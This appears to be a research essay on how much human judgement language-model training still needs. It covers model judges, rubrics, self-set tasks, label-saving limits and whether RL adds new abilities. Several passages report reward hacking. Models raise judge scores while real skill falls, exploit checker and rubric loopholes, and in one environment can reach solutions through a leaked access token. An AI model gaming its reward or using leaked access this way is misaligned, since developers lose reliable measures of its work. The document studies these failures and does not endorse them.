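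| Version | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, no worked examples | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Early R1, after the worked examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The final R1 was hardly better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics, but much better at doing what users asked. DeepSeek changed several things between the two versions, so the human edits can't explain all of the improvement. Still, most of the improvement in following instructions had already appeared in the early version, whose training included the worked examples but not the later rounds of RL. The few thousand examples seem to have made the model much more useful without improving its mathematics.

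### A model that judges against written principles

A program can't check the answers to most requests. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, replaced some human feedback with a model's judgement of how well an answer follows a written principle.

Anthropic's method had two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second, the model produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used those choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, and used the scores for RL.

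People who compared the assistants judged the one trained on model-generated feedback less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. It also tended to explain why it objected to a request, whereas earlier models had often dodged such requests.

Anthropic used no human labels of harmfulness to train the model. But people wrote the sixteen principles and many of the prompts, and Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness. The starting model had also learned to be helpful from human feedback. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude and said that Claude itself uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses.

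DeepSeek used a similar method for the part of R1's training that dealt with general requests. It gave an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, a page of instructions explaining what made an answer helpful, relevant and concise, and told it to write its own answer before comparing two others. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order in case it favoured whichever came first. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear winner. This produced 66,000 comparisons for training a reward model, without anyone having to choose between the answers. The requests came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them.

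DeepSeek also found that such feedback can go wrong. In one run, the model learned to get higher and higher scores from the reward model while its performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final round of RL.

A model judge reuses human data. Everything V3 had learned about helpful answers came from text that people wrote and from earlier training on their preferences, and the instructions only determined which parts of that knowledge to apply. How often such judges agree with people has to be tested separately.

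### A model that grades against a rubric

A general principle such as "be helpful" gives a judge little to go on. A rubric can be specific to one request.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for advising the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and 2 for mentioning a safer painkiller. A judge model checks each criterion separately. An answer that warns about bleeding and names a safer painkiller, but doesn't advise asking a doctor or pharmacist, gets 7 out of 10 points, a score of 0.7. The update then works as before, comparing each score to the group's mean.

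*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as the simplest rubric, with one criterion that a program can check. Its main experiments trained models on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall rating. Models wrote the rubrics, but they worked from reference answers.

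Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. When only the final answer is scored, training reinforces every step that led to a correct one, including errors that happened to cancel out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes rubrics that deduct points for false steps in mathematical reasoning. It also describes an experiment in which combining program-checked scores for closed questions with rubric scores for open ones worked better than using either alone.

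Once a model grades the answers, the next step to automate is writing the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a separate rubric for each research question. Models trained with these rubrics wrote better reports than models trained with rubrics from GPT-5 or with general rubrics written by people. This doesn't show that models write better rubrics than people, because the human rubrics had to cover every question, while each generated rubric covered only one. The rubric writer had also learned from human preferences, so people still contributed, but by teaching a model which criteria matter instead of scoring answers.

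*Writer-R1* (2026) compared model-written criteria with human-curated ones by giving them to models to follow when revising a piece of writing. The model-written criteria came from a small model that had learned from 19,000 examples produced by a larger one. One writing model scored 0.803 with either set of criteria, and two others scored slightly higher with the model-written set, such as 0.864 against 0.838. Differences this small suggest that the two sets work about equally well. But the test used the criteria as advice, and a rubric that makes good advice may still be easy to exploit when a model trains against it for thousands of updates.

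*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) removes people from nearly the whole process. Given a question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes a rubric, writes answers to test it on, compares them, and revises the rubric for up to ten rounds. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then grades eight attempts per question against the finished rubric. Apart from the text these models were trained on, the question is the only part a person may have written.

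### Tasks that the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also tries to do without human-written questions. One pretrained model both invents programming tasks and solves them, and software checks the results by running the code.

Each task involves a short program, an input and an output, and hides one of the three from the model. If the program squares a number and adds 1, the model might have to work out the output for 3, find an input that gives 10, or write the program after seeing several inputs and outputs. Before accepting a proposed task, the software runs the program to check that it works, is safe, and always gives the same result. The model gets one score for solving tasks and another for proposing tasks that it solves only some of the time, since a task that it always or never solves would teach it nothing.

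Although its RL stage used no questions from people, the model scored higher overall on mathematics and coding tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples.

"Zero" refers only to the questions. The model had already read a great deal of human code and mathematics in pretraining. People had also chosen the three types of task, defined the scores, and written the programming language that checks the answers. The language is the hardest of these to replace in other subjects. Running a program shows what it returns, but there is no equivalent check for a diagnosis or a wedding speech. *R-Zero*, a successor from 2025, let one copy of a model set questions for another and took the most common answer as correct. As the questions got harder, more of these answers were wrong.

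Developers of large models have adopted a less radical version, in which software generates many of the tasks before training starts. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes RL in real and synthetic environments. K2-Horizon's developers used a pipeline to generate 5,600 office tasks that required a model to produce finished files. In some of their other tasks, a second model plays a customer who answers questions during the work.

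Somebody still has to build the environment, and its flaws can become part of what the model learns from. K2-Horizon's developers gave the simulated computers a password-like token so that agents could download more from GitHub. The token also mistakenly opened the developers' private files, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. An agent that copies a solution gets the same score as one that works it out.

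### How much of training is now reinforcement learning?

RL was cheap when R1 appeared. DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, which it priced at $294,000. Training the V3 model had taken about 2.8 million hours on the same type of chip, so the extra training added about 5%. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining.

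By January 2026, laboratories were intently focused on scaling up RL and were getting major gains from it, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm. The vendors' work changed too. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which sells training data to customers including Google DeepMind and Meta, was by then working mostly on RL. That describes what customers were buying from one supplier, which may not match how they used their chips.

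The highest published share comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that it used more computing power for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The agency concludes that the same is now true at frontier laboratories, and cites R1 as a sign of the shift. R1 is a poor example because, by its own figures, its RL was about a twentieth the size of V3's training. Cursor's case is also unusual because the company kept adding RL to the same pretrained model, so the computing power spent on RL grew while the amount spent on pretraining stayed fixed.

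K2-Horizon, from November 2026, gives more detail. After pretraining and mid-training, training its largest model took another 13.3 days, with 4.7 spent on RL and 8.6 on imitating examples. Pretraining still used most of the computing power. We can't convert the 4.7 days into an exact share of computing power because the developers trained five specialised copies of the model, partly in parallel, and then merged them. The copies specialised in search, office work, tool use, reasoning and following instructions.

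Chip-hours are also misleading, because chips do fewer calculations per hour during RL, when they spend much of their time generating answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's theoretical capacity and RL only 5–20%. If the true figures were 24% and 12%, RL would do half as many calculations as pretraining in the same number of chip-hours. The number of calculations is therefore a better measure of how much processing went into the model, though chip-hours are better for estimating cost.

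There is reason to expect RL's share to grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing power between pretraining and RL. It found that a small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because a weak model gains little from RL. With larger budgets, more pretraining helped less and less, and the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. Those percentages are for a model with 20 million parameters, almost 19,000 times smaller than K2-Horizon's largest model, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

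### How much of the feedback comes from models?

At least three of K2-Horizon's five specialised copies learned partly or wholly from a model's scores, but the judging models had quite different roles. For search, the judge only checked whether the submitted answer matched a known one in meaning. For tool use, programs checked the final state of a database, and a model graded whatever the programs could not check. For office work, the judge assessed the finished files against each task's criteria. A judge that matches "NYC" to "New York" adds very little of its own, while one that grades a spreadsheet determines much of what the model learns, a difference that a count of "AI feedback" would miss.

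Computing power is another measure. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute used in RL into generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. Scoring takes almost no compute when a program does it, but can take a substantial share when a model does. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on another family of models, says that 32 Nvidia B200 chips were reserved for the judge model throughout each RL stage.

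*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the biggest move away from human scores. For tasks a program cannot check, DeepSeek dropped reward models trained on large numbers of human judgements. Instead, the model grades its own attempts against rubrics, and RL trains it both to answer and to grade. DeepSeek says this works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

DeepSeek doesn't say how many annotations it means by "minimal". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document them only partially. Epoch AI likewise calls the public data on scaling RL thin. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training summaries don't show how many RL prompts people wrote, how many rubrics experts checked, or what share of the scores people gave. So outsiders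 can see that models now give much of the feedback, but not how much human work it still depends on.

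## How many human judgements can a model judge replace?

The most direct way to compare AI feedback with human feedback is to train two copies of the same model, one on people's comparisons and one on another model's, and then ask people which copy is better. Google researchers did this in 2023, and others still rely on their result.

### Training on a model's preferences

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. The human comparisons came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already collected. For the AI version, Google's PaLM 2 Large chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of choices, then used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2 with RL.

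| What human raters found | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the model's before RL | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the model's before RL | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (64% before RL) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they split almost evenly. Part of the gain over the original model came from both trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the win rates for summaries to 61% and 59%, but human and AI feedback were still about equal.

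Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The human figure was a labelling service's list price, and an expert's label would cost far more.

For helpful replies, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices 67.8% of the time, against 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. The two still produced equally good assistants, so a judge doesn't have to match people closely to be useful for training.

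PaLM 2 Large was much stronger than the model it was teaching, whereas a frontier developer has no stronger model to use as a judge. But the small model also worked as a judge. Although it agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, people preferred the resulting model's summaries to the original's 68% of the time. A more serious limitation is that most adults can judge a summary of a Reddit post, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that only specialists can assess.

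*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still cites this experiment as its evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback. However, *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models trained on AI labels did consistently worse across several tasks than models trained on human labels.

Many recent comparisons look only at the judges' verdicts, without training any models. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts agreed with 90.3% of model judges' evaluations of stories and reports. However, the experts saw each judge's scores and reasoning before they answered, and accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement figures for code quality, but human experts scored only 15 of the 54 cases. A model calibrated against their scores labelled the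 other 39, so the figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose two judges each agree with people on 80% of comparisons. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes them by choosing the longer answer when the shorter one is better. Over thousands of updates, the random mistakes largely cancel out, but the second judge's mistakes keep rewarding length, so the model learns to pad its answers.

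*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found differences of this kind between real judges. Three of the four it tested shared a bias related to length. According to the paper, choosing a judge by its average agreement with people can hide such biases.

Judges also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent the bias.

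A judge may prefer its own wrong answers because it can't recognise the mistakes, not because it favours its own work. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it in its answer and then approve of it as a judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge chooses its own bad answers with how often it chooses equally bad answers from another model of similar ability. Only a higher rate for its own answers would show self-preference. Whatever the cause, developers have a problem, because the judge rewards mistakes it would make itself.

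A panel of model judges provides less information than the same number of independent judges when their errors are correlated. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, k judges whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to two when r is about 0.44, and at that correlation a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 2.3.

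### How a trained model exploits a judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm in RL, because training reinforces whatever gets a high score. Gupta and Joshi found that the type of mistake matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct scores. In another, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

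Training can reinforce a loophole only after the model has found it by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept any answer that ignored the required format. A model that the researchers had seeded with the habit of ignoring the format started exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned credit. Another model, which had not been seeded, wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. A judge that appears safe with one model can therefore still fail with another.

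Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed this process with rubrics. They trained a small model on medical questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one to decide which criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria the model had newly earned credit for. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one.

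The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied something it should have stated. On the separate HealthBench test, the model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. Its training score kept rising, so the developer would have needed another measure to know when to stop training.

The strong judge did not solve the whole problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, with very little on things it should avoid.

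No people took part in that final comparison, and each set-up had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells human feedback. Still, the same three model judges gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so following a rubric accurately cannot be enough.

### Why a judge saves at most half of the labels

Developers also need to measure how good a new model is. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many human labels a model judge can save in this task.

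Suppose a judge scores 100,000 of a model's answers and passes 85% of them. People check a random sample of 510 answers and find that the judge's pass rate on them is 4 percentage points too high. The developer subtracts 4 and estimates that the model is right 81% of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from using only 510 human labels to estimate the judge's bias, since the judge has scored so many answers that its scores add almost none.

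Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With unlimited judge scores and the best possible weighting, the variance of the estimate is:

(1 − ρ²) × the variance from the human labels alone

If ρ is 0.7, the variance falls to 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 of its value without the judge. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, so 510 human labels plus the judge are as precise as 1,000 human labels alone. Adding more judge scores can't improve on this.

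Dorner and colleagues first used the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical limit on the precision of estimates, to prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They then considered every way of dividing the judge's errors between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates.

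For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is also right about 900 of the answers. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and makes its 100 mistakes by rejecting right ones, so half of its 200 rejections are mistaken. The table gives the same best case for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of both model and judge | Highest possible ρ² | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
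|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 833 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 625 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 556 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 505 |

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores are informative. If the model being judged is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The theorem assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that their labels are always correct. It also assumes that the judge is no better than the model. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible saving in human labels rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. Judges can save much more, then, on weak models or on tasks where checking an answer is far easier than producing it. In the main experiments, the saving exceeded a factor of 2 only when leading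 models judged a much weaker one. The same limit applies when labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers stand in for an expert's.

The theorem limits the proportion of human labels a model judge can save, but the number still needed may be small. Measuring a score of about 80% to within one percentage point takes roughly 6,100 human labels, or 3,800 with the best judge the theorem allows at that level of accuracy. By comparison, training R1-Zero took 5.3 million scores.

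### Does the limit apply to training?

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply directly to RL training. The theorem is about estimating an average without bias, whereas RL only needs scores that usually rank better answers above worse ones. If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, subtracting the group's mean score removes the error. If it makes random errors, Gupta and Joshi note that the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − (rate of wrong approvals) − (rate of wrong rejections). With both rates at 10%, the signal is 80% as strong, and the developer can make up for much of that with more attempts. Lee and colleagues' AI labels replaced all the human comparisons for their tasks, which would be impossible if the limit governed training.

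But the theorem doesn't account for the way a model changes its answers in response to the judge during training. The answers stay the same in evaluation, so this problem doesn't arise there, but a correction for the judge's bias measured at the start of training can be wrong a few hundred steps later. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies how to train on a few human comparisons and many biased AI ones, which requires knowing how the two differ. People would have to label some of the model's new answers during training to keep that knowledge current.

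The limit also affects developers who train entirely on AI feedback, because they still have to find out whether the new model is better. At the frontier, the available judges may be no more accurate than the model being tested. If so, the theorem implies that a judge can replace at most half of the human judgements needed to evaluate the model on tasks without an answer key.

### Sending only some items to people

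A developer can have a model judge label most items and send people only the ones it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 items. It is right on 95% of the 800 easy ones and 60% of the 200 hard ones, so it makes 120 mistakes. If people correctly relabel 200 randomly chosen items, about 96 mistakes remain. If they correctly relabel the 200 hard items instead, 40 remain.

Targeting made a similar difference in a training experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. A model trained on its own most common answers eventually collapsed. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues did this, the summaries were no better than with human labels alone.

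*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another division of labour, in which one careful human decision can influence many AI labels. People verify a set of comparisons. For each new pair, the software retrieves up to eight similar verified examples and shows them to the model that labels the pair, along with most of the human annotators' guidelines.

All of these methods depend on finding the items where human help matters. Disagreement between judges is a natural signal, but it fails when the judges make the same mistakes. If nine judges provide only as much information as two independent judges, they will often all agree on a wrong answer, and nobody will send those items to a person. A developer can guard against this by also having people check a small random sample of items.

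### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

Experts can also contribute their knowledge by writing the rubric. If a doctor writes ten criteria for one question, and a model answers it 16 times in each of five passes through the data, a model judge makes 800 judgements using those criteria. The doctor makes far fewer judgements than if she scored every answer, but each affects much more of the training.

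Models can also write rubrics, but they write better ones when given reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Rubrics as Rewards*, models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics that an AI wrote from reference answers, and 32.0 when the AI had no reference answers. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed fine-grained clinical criteria. But that study measured similarity to the human rubrics, and a different rubric may be equally good.

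*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used a model to write rubrics for sections of scientific papers, then used the rubrics to compare expert writing with a model's. The first rubrics wrongly favoured the model's text because they were long checklists of content. They rewarded cramming a whole paper's content into every section and penalised experts for sensibly leaving things out. A model then revised the instructions for writing rubrics, using expert texts that the earlier rubrics had marked down. By the fourth round, the rubrics favoured the experts' writing.

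The goal of that revision was to make expert writing win, so the reversal doesn't prove that the new rubrics are better in general. It does show that a model can extract experts' standards from examples of their finished work, without the experts having to write the criteria.

Model-written rubrics can still improve a model without such examples. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three models on AI-written rubrics for 2,000 user requests, and all three did better on two standard tests. However, GPT-4.1 was the judge, so the improvement may partly reflect preferences it shares with the rubric writer. Comparisons judged by people would be more convincing.

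### Checkable answers, taste, values and local knowledge

For mathematics and code, a program can often judge answers instead of a person. People are still useful for checking the program. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, were wrong. When a model wrote new tests to repair faulty ones, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected a correct solution. A person only has to fix such a test once, and the program can then use it to score any number of attempts.

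Matters of taste have no correct answers to check against, and people often disagree about them. Lee and colleagues cite figures showing that people agree 73–77% of the time on which summary is better. Their best AI judge agreed with people 78% of the time, but its test was easier because it included only pairs where the human raters had been confident. An AI judge can probably replace most human comparisons when the goal is to match the tastes of typical readers. The standard is still what people like, so developers need to ask some people to find out whether a judge has drifted from it.

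Values raise the further question of whose judgement should count. In Lee and colleagues' study, AI feedback produced harmless replies more often than human feedback did, so a model can apply a widely shared standard well, perhaps more consistently than hired raters. But if two communities disagree about what is harmful, making the judge more accurate doesn't settle which standard it should use. Lee and colleagues recommended that trained human experts remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

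Local and professional knowledge is the hardest to replace, since much of it may never have been written down. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on decisions that European executives face and found that the models fell short of expert judgement. The one AI judge it tried showed the biases known from other studies. Expert evaluation was more trustworthy but hard to repeat, because once the experts are no longer available, the organisers can't add newer models to the comparison without rerunning the whole study.

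## Does reinforcement learning teach abilities that human text did not?

Board games are the clearest case of a program moving beyond human examples. AlphaGo began by learning from databases of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

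AlphaZero started with random parameters, and its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. At the end of each training game, software applied the rules to score it as a win, draw or loss. Training made AlphaZero better at predicting results and more likely to choose the moves that its own look-ahead search favoured. After four hours of training on about five thousand chips, it played better than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It had also discovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

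After AlphaZero, centuries of recorded games were almost useless for building a strong chess program. Most human data would be almost useless for building language models if they could learn the same way, but they can do so only in part.

A game between two copies of a program always ends in a result, so even random play produces scores to learn from. Random text almost never produces a useful score, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token answers, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that RL for language models therefore starts from a pretrained model, which already writes sensible attempts. They suspect that this also limits the model, because attempts unlike anything in its training text usually fail. Games also differ from language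 tasks in that software can score any game of chess, but not most answers to users' requests.

### What a model can do in 256 attempts

RL might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model use its old ones more dependably. Researchers try to tell the difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

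pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Since p is unknown, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices with no correct attempt. If 3 of 10 attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

Suppose a test has two problems, and RL changes a model's chance of solving each one as follows:

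| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The model is now seven times as likely to be right on a single attempt. But it can no longer solve problem B at all, though it used to when given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared pretrained models, mostly from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with versions that had been through RL. The RL-trained versions did better on one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. One run, tested on hard mathematics problems, went like this:

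| RL updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. The researchers read the pretrained model's solutions to six of the hardest problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for five, so lucky guesses don't explain much of its result.

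They concluded that the pretrained model sets the limit on what current RL can achieve. If so, RL-trained models still get their abilities from the text they learned from, and human writing keeps its total value no matter how much RL follows. But the run in the table used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million, so it's weak evidence about what much larger runs can do.

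Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It solved more problems than its pretrained version, whether the models had few or many attempts at each. Training on this text taught the model something that RL had not, although another model wrote the text.

### Longer and better-aimed training

One reply is that most of the training in the RL runs was wasted. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%. More training on the problem can hardly raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances on other problems. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%,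 while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This makes the failed attempts less likely and other attempts more likely. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the pretrained model's. They also found that some problems the pretrained model had failed 256 times became solvable early in ordinary RL, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

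Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If its chance of success is 0.2% per attempt, it will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. So for some of the newly solvable problems, RL may have raised a success rate that was already above zero.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to the same kind of problem, one that the pretrained model solves so rarely that no correct attempt appears during RL. Training on other problems then eliminates even those rare successes. Keeping the model close to its pretrained version on such problems improved its results on one attempt and on many. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to be partly a fault in the training method, and developers can reduce it.

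*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reported that training for much longer lets a model solve new problems. Yang (2026) is more sceptical in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which compared 20 RL-trained models, including a later version of ProRL's, with the models they started from. Each model had eight attempts at problems in physics and mathematics. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more consistently. At most 2.1 percentage points came from problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model solved, about five held up when Yang checked further. For the ProRL model, the whole gain in physics came from finishing within the length limit.

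All 20 starting models could already reason at length, so RL had less to add. Pretraining text also covers Yang's subjects well, whereas reports of large gains tend to involve artificial puzzles that it hardly covers.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from RL to a small share of the tokens in a model's answers. They had a pretrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL, which had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

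The pretrained model could evidently carry out most of the steps. RL had taught the RL-trained model what to choose at a few key points, and using the pretrained model's own top choices at those points recovered much less of the gain. RL did add something, but it was small compared with everything the model had learned from text.

### What pretraining has to supply

No one knows exactly what data a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models entirely on artificial arithmetic stories that required 2 to 10 operations. RL on stories of that length made the models more reliable but did not raise pass@128. RL on stories with 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than in pretraining, raised pass@128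 on longer problems by up to 42%. RL can therefore extend an ability, at least when the training problems are only slightly harder than those the model can already solve.

They also varied how often the pretraining data included a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL could teach the model to solve hard problems in a setting that made up 1% of the data, even though the pretraining examples in that setting were all very simple. It could not do so when the setting was absent or made up only 0.1%.

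Reinforcement learning on a rare subject fails without a little text about it, so models need some writing from people who know the subject. Once there is enough, more of their writing may add little. It is unclear how much a frontier model would need, because the experiment doesn't show whether the text's share of the data matters or its amount. Here, 1% of the data was 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.001% of a ten-trillion-token collection.

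RL may also need a starting point to teach models to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions such as f and g separately, and RL then taught them to work out f(g(x)). In a different setting, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that knowing the separate skills was not enough. RL extended models' ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if they had already imitated some two-part solutions. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but left it near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

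A model can also learn habits from its training text that help it improve through practice. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used identical RL to train two small models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

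Before RL, Qwen already tended to check its results and to backtrack when an approach failed, while Llama rarely did. Researchers showed Llama examples of these habits before RL, and after RL it matched Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples padded with meaningless text of the same length didn't help, so the habits mattered more than correct solutions or longer answers.

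The researchers then looked for these habits in collections of mathematical web pages and found few examples, perhaps because people publish finished solutions and throw away their failed attempts. They selected pages that did show the habits, had a model rewrite them as worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text, about as much as 70 novels. After RL, Llama again matched Qwen, while a version trained on similar pages without the habits improved little.

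A record of someone getting stuck and recovering can therefore be worth more to a developer than another polished solution. Such records are scarce, but Claude wrote the Countdown examples, so the developer of a weaker model could teach it these habits without paying people to demonstrate them.

### Improvement from random scores
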